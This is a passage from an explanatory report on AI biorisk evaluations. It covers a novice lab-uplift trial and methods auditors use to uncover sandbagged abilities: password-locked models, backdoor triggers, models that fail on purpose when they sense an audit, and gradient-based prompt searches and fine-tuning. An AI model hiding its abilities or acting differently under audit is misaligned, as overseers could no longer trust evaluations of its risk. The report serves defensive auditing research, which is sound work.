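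On one long virology task, the models gave no advantage. The internet-only group scored 58.2%, and the group with models scored 53.4%. Both groups had the published paper that described the method, and models may help less when a person already has the right document. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

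Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials of a task closer than an exam to what an attacker would do. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet.

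It is hard to tell how worrying that result is. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, that Anthropic didn't publish its grading rubric. Anthropic set its threshold for significant risk at five times the internet-only score of 25%, which would be 125%, and didn't explain whether scores could go above 100%.

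### The trial with 153 novices

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures. The trial found no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so a model had little room to help. Anthropic then helped fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models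 before being assigned to a group.

The participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the main skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't replicate on its own. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

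Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The table gives the success rate for each task. Most of the rates come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
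| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and among the 128 people who attended nearly every session it was significant, with success rates of 79.7% with models and 62.5% without. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. This was one of many comparisons, so chance may explain some of the difference.

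Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has also passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start can carry over to later steps.

### What nine completions can rule out

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or raising them to more than two and a half times what they would be without models. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

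Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the trial's test to show a significant benefit. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the benefit only 36% of the time. If they tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, it would detect the benefit 73% of the time.

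The trial can rule out a very large effect. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. About 31 people in the model group would have finished at that rate, but only four did.

Outside experts were also too optimistic about the novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median predicted success rates were 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial clearly rules out the 27%, but because novices in both groups did worse than expected, it doesn't rule out the improvement of about 2.25 times that the two predictions imply.

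Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that having a language model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models help at all. The estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered comparison. It suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit and probably not a large one.

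Evidence from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that models help more. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, and that novices with models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding concerns written procedures, and the trial shows how much can still go wrong after that stage. The second doesn't by itself show that the novices succeeded because of the models, since five of Hong and colleagues' novices completed the core tasks without a model.

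Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. After the forecasters saw the first result, their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026.

Even a large effect in a trial would not mean that a disaster was likely. The forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and lowered this to 0.2% when they learned the result. If a future trial found that models made success five times as likely, with 25% succeeding with them and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7%, roughly double their original figure.

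### Knowledge or skill?

One explanation for the gap between exam and trial is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn from a mentor and by failing many times. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a novice will still be unable to do the work even with perfect instructions from a model.

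The usual reply is that some tacit knowledge can be put into words, even though people rarely write it down. A baker can explain that dough needs longer to rise on a cold day, which a recipe may not mention. Troubleshooting exams such as the VCT test this kind of knowledge, and models do well on them. The baker would find it much harder to explain how to shape a loaf by feel, and no written exam tests that. Ho and Berg call this physical skill "somatic" tacit knowledge. They think sceptics somewhat overstate its importance, because expert virologists don't seem to regard it as a much greater obstacle than other kinds of tacit knowledge.

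The trial provides evidence for both sides. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy. More than half of the internet-only group still succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices can learn some physical skills by watching someone else, and that text is a poor substitute.

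People did much worse at assembling DNA, although an important part of the task, choosing the right pieces and method, needs only a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 56 of those seemed to request the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. It seems that most people knew what to do but failed at the lab work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56).

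Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". So even the first of the four steps sometimes failed, even though the researchers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on the VCT and LAB-Bench. A novice may leave out details that an exam question would supply, and may not recognise a wrong answer. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

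Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at handling badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible, particularly for the DNA task. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right pieces and method still failed, so better advice wouldn't have removed every obstacle.

### Which exams are most informative?

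Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in 2025 and found that known-answer exams made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common exams were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP.

They consider the VCT by far the most informative of the three because it covers practical problems in virology. Many WMDP questions seemed to them more like science quiz questions. They also doubt that the errors planted in ProtocolQA's procedures resemble the mistakes people make in practice, and note that an attacker could look up the correct published version.

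This ranking seems reasonable, but it is based on reading the questions, not on evidence that VCT scores predict success in a laboratory. The trial can't show whether they do, because participants could switch between models with different scores. To test this directly, researchers would give each group of participants a model with a low, middling or high score, and check whether success rates rose with the scores. With completion rates around 6%, the groups would have to be very large.

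No exam tests whether an attacker could obtain a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, which Ho and Berg list as the other main objection from sceptics. The trial didn't test this either, since it provided both, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The work may have been harder in other ways, because the participants had only eight weeks, no colleagues to ask, and presumably less determination than somebody planning an attack.

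### Can a low score rule danger out?

Ho and Berg state a rule that many people in the field accept. A model that does badly on these exams probably adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous. The first half of the rule depends on two assumptions:

- **The exam covers the knowledge the task needs.** A model might do badly on virology questions and still be good at working out how to assemble DNA. Somebody who already knew virology might need help only with that.
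- **The model showed what it knows.** A password-locked model would get a low score too, and so might one that refuses many of the questions or handles the format badly.

An invented example shows how much the second assumption matters. Suppose that 20 models in 100 could give a novice serious help in a laboratory, and that 19 of those 20 score high on an exam. Of the other 80, 48 also score high, because they know the answers but fail at a later step. As the rule describes, a high score then raises the chance that a model could give such help only from 20% to 28% (19 out of 67), while a low score reduces it to 3% (1 out of 33).

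Now suppose that six of the 20 dangerous models hide their ability and score low. About seven dangerous models and the 32 harmless ones then score low, so a low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%. Six in 20 is probably far too high for the models that companies sell today, but an auditor who suspects a particular developer can't assume that the figure is close to zero.

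The second half of the rule has better support, since high-scoring models in the trial gave novices no significant help with the complete task. But Hong and colleagues' result applies only to novices. A high score should still raise an auditor's estimate of the risk, and by more when the likely users are trained biologists, who can ask better questions and spot more of the wrong answers.

### What developers do when exams can't rule danger out

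In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that until recently companies could point to models doing worse than experts on biology exams as one reason to think the risk was low. Models now do better than experts on most of these exams, so companies can no longer make that argument.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, including filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It called this a precaution because it had not shown that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, but could no longer confidently rule it out. OpenAI and Google also added precautions that year. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, even though they did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons.

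This policy puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right when a mistake could be catastrophic and the precaution is a filter. But the filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Trials could show whether the filters are worth that drawback, and the METR post proposes running them about twice a year to check the conclusions drawn from the exams. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

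A trial's results will therefore often arrive after people have been using the model for months. If the trial finds a serious risk, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, but nobody can recall an open model. The post advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

The same precautions would be hard to justify for every low-scoring model, because almost every small model in use scores low. The auditor still has to decide whether to believe a low score, and that depends on how hard someone has tried to raise it.

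## How do known answers let an auditor search for a hidden capability with gradients?

An auditor who has a model's weights can use the exam's answer key to search for prompts that might raise a low score, instead of guessing them. The auditor computes a gradient for the prompt, changes the prompt slightly and repeats the calculation hundreds of times.

### The quantity to minimise

Suppose the exam has *N* questions, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, with correct answers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The auditor adds the same extra text *s* to every question and looks for the text that minimises

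*L*(*s*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*, *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*, *q*ᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer given the added text and question *i*. *L*(*s*) is the ordinary loss, averaged over the exam. The search changes *s* and keeps the model's weights fixed. When it ends, the auditor adds the new text to each held-out question and measures the model's accuracy.

Every term in the sum contains a correct answer, so nobody can compute the loss without the answer key. In a multiple-choice exam, the answer is usually a single token, such as "B", so the auditor needs to run the model only once per question. For a longer answer, the auditor adds up the log probabilities of its tokens.

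The gradient search uses the loss instead of the exam score because the loss responds to every small change in probability. The score changes only when a different option becomes the model's first choice, so most tiny changes to the prompt leave it unchanged, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

The right letter varies from question to question, so text that pushes the model towards one letter achieves little. If the four letters are equally common in the key, a prompt that makes the model ignore the questions can't bring the average loss below log 4, or about 1.39. To reach a lower loss, the model has to use the questions, as a password-locked model does when the password is present.

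The auditor also has to choose which probabilities to count. In the earlier planet example, the model gave a probability of 0.25 to the right letter and 0.35 to the word "The". Counting all tokens, the loss is 1.39. Counting only the four letters, the right one has a probability of 0.25/0.65, or 0.38, and the loss is 0.96. A search that counts all tokens may at first only get the model to reply with a letter. That can be useful if the model tends to refuse, but the resulting drop in loss makes the search seem to have discovered more than it has.

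### One step of the search

The probabilities in this example are invented. Each question has four options, and the auditor has taken one step.

| Question | Right answer | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet orbits closest to the Sun? | Mercury | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| How many sides does a hexagon have? | Six | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
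| What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| Average loss | | | 1.64 | | 1.51 |

Suppose that after the step the model still gives a wrong option the highest probability on all three questions. Its score is zero out of three, as it was before, but the loss has fallen from 1.64 to 1.51, so the auditor knows the change was in a useful direction. The loss on the hexagon question rose slightly, which is normal because the step is chosen to lower the average loss. After many such steps, the right answers may become more probable than the wrong ones.

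### Soft prompts

A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. The vectors are 1,024 numbers long in the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open research models. A soft prompt is a short run of vectors of this kind that don't have to match any real token, so the auditor can adjust them by any amount:

1. Insert some starting vectors alongside each question.
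2. Run the model on a batch of questions and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inserted vectors.
4. Move the vectors a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat.

In symbols, each step replaces *s* with *s* − *η*∇*L*(*s*), where ∇*L*(*s*) is the gradient and *η* is a small number that sets the step size.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes using this method to look for hidden abilities. It argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide features of its workings from a soft prompt, because the training process could already "see" them. This seems too strong. Training adjusted the weights, whereas a soft prompt changes only the input, and the gradient at the starting vectors may not point toward a password far from them. Nordby's runs were sometimes unstable, and he had too little computing power to finish most of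 them.

A soft prompt also can't be translated into words, so nobody could type it into a chatbot. This makes it a less persuasive demonstration than a password, and it doesn't clearly meet Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability, which refers to prompts. Nordby sees the lack of a text version as an advantage, because people who can send the model only text can't use a soft prompt that brings out a dangerous ability.

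### How far away is an ability?

Nordby counts how many soft-prompt vectors a model needs before it performs a task well. For a model *M*, a set of training examples *D* and a target loss *T*, he defines the conditional distance as

*C*(*M*, *D*, *T*) = min { *n* : *L*(*M*, *D*, *n*) ≤ *T* }

where *L*(*M*, *D*, *n*) is the loss after training a soft prompt of *n* vectors. If one vector is enough, the ability is close to the surface. If hundreds are not enough, the model may not have the ability in any form that its input can reach.

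Many tasks have no obvious target loss. For these, Nordby looks for the point at which an extra vector stops helping, which he calls conditional saturation. It is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*M*, *D*, *n*) − *L*(*M*, *D*, *n* + 1) is no more than some small number *ε*. (The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, which must be a slip, because any improvement at all would then meet the condition.)

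These are his losses for the 410-million-parameter Pythia:

| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating a nine-token phrase | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predicting the token eight places ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path on a small grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
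| Ordinary next-token prediction | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The first row shows an ability that the model had but was not using. One vector cut the loss from 19.8 to 0.158, which raised the typical probability of the right token from about one in 400 million to about 85%. Even 64 vectors brought no improvement on ordinary prediction, the task the model was built for. Nordby takes this as a sign that the model had no unused ability at that task, as he expected.

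The chess results are harder to interpret. The loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia fell from 2.40 with no soft-prompt vectors to 1.01 with 64 and 0.91 with 1,024, yet the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the soft prompt had combined bits of the model's machinery that imitate the look of chess notation. A falling loss doesn't always mean that a useful skill is emerging, so an auditor has good reason to report exam accuracy too.

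One of his experiments resembles a password lock. TinyLlama, another small model, comes in an original version and a version fine-tuned for chat. The chat version was slightly worse at ordinary prediction, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310 for the original. Giving each version 64 input vectors lowered the losses to 2.294 for chat and 2.285 for the original, shrinking the gap by almost two thirds. Changing only the input reversed much of fine-tuning's effect on the loss, though that effect was tiny.

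These numbers are not suitable as audit thresholds, because all the models were small and none of the tasks was a hazard exam. The count is also hard to compare between models. Larger models use longer vectors (512 numbers in the smallest Pythia he tested and 1,024 in the largest), which may account for some of their apparent ease. The measure is more useful within a single model. An auditor could count how many vectors it takes to reach the same accuracy on held-out virology questions and on medical licensing questions, and ask the developer about any large difference.

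### Searching over real words

A search for a password that somebody could type has to use real tokens, and no token is halfway between "cat" and "dog". With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every token in every position of a 20-token prompt would take a million trials for each change.

The gradient greatly reduces the computation this takes. If *e* is the vector of the current token, *e*′ is the vector of a possible replacement and *g* is the gradient at that position, then making the swap should change the loss by roughly (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*. The computer can calculate this for the whole vocabulary at once. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one, so the auditor uses it only to shortlist tokens for exact testing. Suppose the estimated reductions in loss are 0.40 for "maple" and 0.25 for "river", but exact tests give 0.05 and 0.20. The auditor would then choose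 "river".

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built a search of this kind for audits and called it ARCA. It works through the prompt one position at a time:

1. Put several random tokens in the position, compute the gradient for each and take the average.
2. Use the average to rank every token in the vocabulary.
3. Test the highest-ranked tokens exactly and keep the best.
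4. Move to the next position, and continue until the prompt works or the budget runs out.

Earlier methods computed the gradient only at the current token. Jones and colleagues thought that averaging gradients over random tokens would give a better approximation across the whole vocabulary, and this improved their results.

ARCA was designed for a broader problem than an exam. It can search for a prompt *x* and an output *o* together by maximising *φ*(*x*, *o*) + *λ* log *p*(*o* | *x*). The function *φ* scores whatever the auditor is worried about, such as a harmless prompt with an abusive reply, and *λ* sets the weight on how likely the model is to produce that reply. Much of ARCA's design is for choosing the output. On an exam, the answer key already fixes the output, so only the second term remains, which is the exam loss for one question with the sign reversed. The averaging still helps,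 but ARCA has no other advantage here.

The answer key also avoids a problem that Jones and colleagues ran into. They used a neural network to judge whether an output was abusive, but the search found outputs that the network misclassified, so they switched to a simpler word-by-word score. A search on an exam doesn't need a network to judge outputs, although it will exploit errors in the key just as readily.

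Their tests used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were already old. In one, they searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce particular abusive phrases. For three-token phrases that at least one method got GPT-2 to produce, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA, two earlier methods. Across all three-token phrases, every method failed more often than it succeeded. The problems Jones and colleagues say they left unsolved include proving that a model *doesn't* have some bad behaviour.

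They also took 100 prompts found using GPT-2 and tried them on the larger GPT-3, where half produced the same first token. An auditor without access to a model's weights might therefore search for prompts using an open model and try them on the closed one. This could help find weaknesses that many models share, but not a password that a developer planted in only one.

### What has improved since ARCA

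Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published later in 2023, compares possible swaps at every position in each round instead of choosing a position first. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a seemingly minor change that substantially improves performance. It also mentions a version that makes the search 5.6 times faster by using a small model to discard weak candidates before the large model tests the rest.

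GCG's prompts are often gibberish. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) penalises text to which the model assigns low probability, so it favours prompts that a person might write. This would help an auditor look for a password like Roger's bland sentence about a 3D film, but it would steer the search away from a password made of random characters.

A search that swaps one token at a time can also get stuck where only changing two or three tokens together would help. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried two fixes in *ContextBench*. One has GPT-4o rewrite the candidates every 50 rounds. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most and has a second language model fill in the rest. When the goal was to find fluent text that activates particular features inside a model, the second method beat ordinary EPO on 60% of the features and lost on 37%.

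### Checking the result on held-out questions

A search can lower the loss by fitting the prompt to the particular questions it uses. There was little chance of this with Nordby's soft prompts, because he trained them on between 11 million and 43 million tokens of text for each task and never completed a full pass through any dataset. An exam is far smaller. If each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP takes about 100 tokens, the set has fewer than 130,000 tokens, and a search as long as Nordby's would go through it about a hundred times or more.

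Soft prompts have plenty of room to store answers. The key to 700 four-option questions contains 1,400 bits of information, two for each question, while a single soft-prompt vector of 1,024 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds more than 16,000. The model might not be able to use answers stored this way, but the auditor can't rule it out. A prompt made of ordinary text holds much less. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 312 bits, enough to specify 156 of the 700 answers. If a 20-token text prompt raised the score on all 700 questions from 25% to 80%, most of that rise could not come from answers stored in the prompt.

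The remedy is the split that Roger recommended for fine-tuning, where the auditor searches with some questions and tests with the rest. But an auditor can easily undo it by using the test questions to choose among prompts. Suppose an auditor runs 20 searches, tests all 20 prompts on the same 100 held-out questions and reports the best score. Even if every prompt leaves the model guessing, the best will score about 33% on average, because it was the luckiest of 20. The auditor should choose the prompt with one set of questions and report its score on another set that played no part in the search.

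### The password, or any prompt that works?

A search can succeed without finding the developer's password, since other prompts may also work. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has an ability can use any reasonable prompt that raises its score on held-out questions. The password matters more to an investigator who wants to show that the developer hid the ability on purpose.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 measured both kinds of success. Maloyan and colleagues describe a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, in which the organisers had planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. "Recall" measured how closely their triggers resembled the planted ones, and a second score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when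 given their triggers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Resemblance to planted triggers | Success in producing the target |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target, but their triggers resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences would. Sentences drawn from a similar source would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts often share a few words by chance.

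The planted triggers were often not the best ones available. When the contestants started a search from a planted trigger, it moved to a string that worked better, so the loss did not favor the original. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, therefore add a separate stage to tell planted triggers from other strings that behave like them. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which also reports on the competition, suggests that the gap between the two kinds of success grows with model size, but does not test this.

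The two GCG rows are a reason to be cautious about interpreting failed searches, since the same basic method scored 0.068 in its standard version and 0.987 in the winners' version. Part of the difference may come from a trick that Maloyan and colleagues credit to Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, 2024). A search for one trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. An auditor who suspects a single password can't use this trick because they have no known triggers to start from.

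The 0.987 figure also doesn't give the odds of unlocking an ability, because contestants only had to make the model repeat a fixed text, which simple searches without gradients could do too. An auditor using an exam has to find one prompt that produces different right answers to hundreds of questions, including questions not used in the search.

### Passwords of one, two and three tokens

ContextBench is closer to the exam problem. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, to answer school science questions wrongly when a password was present. The passwords "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower" were one, two and three tokens long. They then used EPO and GCG to search for text that made wrong answers more probable.

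EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found the longer ones. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward until the complete password is in place. Suppose a locked model has a loss of 1.39 without its three-token password and 0.11 with it. If the first token alone leaves the loss at 1.39, nothing marks that token as correct. A drop even to 1.30 would let the search keep the token and look for the next.

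Without such hints, the auditor has to use trial and error. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. At 1,000 candidates a second, trying every one-token password would take about four minutes, every two-token password about two years, and every three-token password about half a million years. So for a one-token password, trying them all would be more dependable than either gradient method.

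A password-locked model does badly unless the password is present, and these models do the opposite. That may have made the search harder, because many distracting texts can make a model get science questions wrong, so the search could make progress without finding the password. Fewer texts would probably make a locked model answer hundreds of questions correctly. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on locked models with a hazard exam.

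In another experiment, the model failed on purpose when the prompt suggested that somebody was auditing it. EPO could not find such prompts from the known answers alone. Graham and colleagues then used examples of the trigger to train a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, and had EPO search for text that activated the probe. The text it found made the model fail on purpose almost every time. The gradient search evidently worked once it had a better target, but an auditor who already had examples of the trigger would have little need to search for it.

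### Leaky triggers and recent searches

Many models with planted triggers respond to more than the exact phrase. In *ContextBench*, a model meant to react to news headlines from 2023 sometimes reacted to a single word. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. These unintended responses help guide a search and make it more likely that some prompt other than the password will work.

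Recent methods can recover the exact trigger in some simple cases. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) states that none of the earlier methods it reviews had been shown to find the true trigger, and claims to find it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested a search over real tokens on models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. The search did far better than rival methods on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Several of those rivals could recover only a one-token trigger, and only on some models. The largest model named in these tests has about four billion parameters. A trigger that always leads to the same category is also a simpler target than one that unlocks knowledge of a subject.

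Another approach relies on models memorising their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that has the model generate text freely, looks for recurring phrases and tests them as possible triggers. It works without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. When a trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six cases. This approach might suit password-locked models, since Roger put the same password into half of his training examples. The auditor could add each recurring phrase to the exam questions and use the answer key to see whether the score rose, without needing a gradient.

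The scanner depends on the trigger appearing in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was a broad topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the topic, and it would not have set off the behaviour.

A public contest in 2026 gives some idea of how hard the problem is on a large model. The trading firm Jane Street planted triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a much smaller warm-up model. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, entrants received the full weights and could inspect the models' internal activity. Another contestant relays the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the warm-up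 trigger, which was the first 15 digits of pi, although a general mention of pi often worked too. Three people fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The contestants had to discover both the hidden behaviour and its trigger, whereas an auditor with an exam already knows what a successful prompt should do. Few contestants could have run models this large themselves, and an auditor would need enough computing power to run one many thousands of times.

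More computing power won't always be enough, because in theory a model can have a trigger that no efficient search can find. But an auditor with the weights can change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) did this to 11 password-locked models while they ran, and recovered about as much of the hidden ability as fine-tuning did, without finding the password.

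## Is it better to fine-tune the model than to search for a prompt?

So far, fine-tuning has been better than prompt search at bringing out hidden abilities. It has unlocked most of the password-locked models that researchers have tried it on, sometimes with a single example, whereas gradient searches have struggled to find passwords longer than one token. However, a prompt that works is better evidence of what the model could already do.

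### Train on one part, test on the other

Fine-tuning lowers the same exam loss as a prompt search, but it changes the weights and adds no text. Roger's train-and-test method, with an extra part of the exam for deciding when to stop training, has five steps:

1. Give the original model the whole exam and record its answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into a training part, a checking part and a test part. Keep questions about the same scenario together, so that the training part doesn't give away answers in the test part.
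3. Train a copy of the model on the training part, with the correct answers, going through it several times.
4. After each pass, mark the copy on the checking part. Keep the version that does best.
5. Give that version the test part once, and compare its answers with the original model's answers to the same questions.

An auditor could split the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP into 400 for training, 100 for checking and 773 for the test. A test score of 70% would then have a margin of error of about three points.

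A short exam such as HPCT, with 100 questions, is harder to split. If the auditor keeps only 20 questions for the test, the margin of error is about 20 points. The auditor can instead divide the exam into five groups of 20 and train five copies of the model, each on a different 80 questions. Each copy is then tested on the 20 questions it hasn't seen, so every question is held out once. The auditor has to fix the length of training in advance, since there is no checking part.

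### Cost and access

Fine-tuning usually takes much less computing than searching over real words. Training on 400 questions for four passes means running the model 1,600 times. Each run takes roughly three times as much computing as an ordinary one, because it also calculates a gradient for the weights. A word search that tests 250 possible swaps per round on 20 questions, for 500 rounds, takes 2.5 million ordinary runs, or about 500 times as much computing as the fine-tuning. Soft prompts avoid most of this computing because they don't require testing swaps one by one.

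Fine-tuning a model of about seven billion parameters on a task with long answers took Greenblatt and colleagues about one hour per run on a single graphics processor. Larger models need more memory, because training stores extra numbers for the weights it changes. For the auditing game described below, the testers spread each run over eight processors, enough to fit models of 70 billion parameters or more.

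Fine-tuning can also require less access, since a developer's fine-tuning interface is enough for it but not for a gradient search.

### Five tasks

Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on five tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, answering MMLU questions, and a toy task of applying simple functions to a row of digits. For the first four, they took models of about seven billion parameters and locked them to imitate a weaker model. They used separate questions for the locking, the unlocking and the final test. A real auditor can't be sure of this separation, because a developer could have built the lock with the same public questions the auditor uses to undo it.

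On the tasks with long answers, training hundreds of times on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, the same recovery took a few hundred questions.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete written answer carries more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. They chose the training length using the test scores, which slightly inflates the results, but they had only three lengths to choose from each time.

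The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models scored higher than Llama but often far lower than they did with the password, however many answers they were trained on. The researchers point out that this weakens a test Anthropic reported in 2024, in which it fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude to measure Claude 3's abilities in weapons and hacking. An exam with a sound answer key avoids this problem because experts supply the answers.

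On the code explanation task, training on the reference explanations left the score well below the score with the password, even though those explanations were good demonstrations. Training the locked model on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed the gap, but an auditor would not have those answers.

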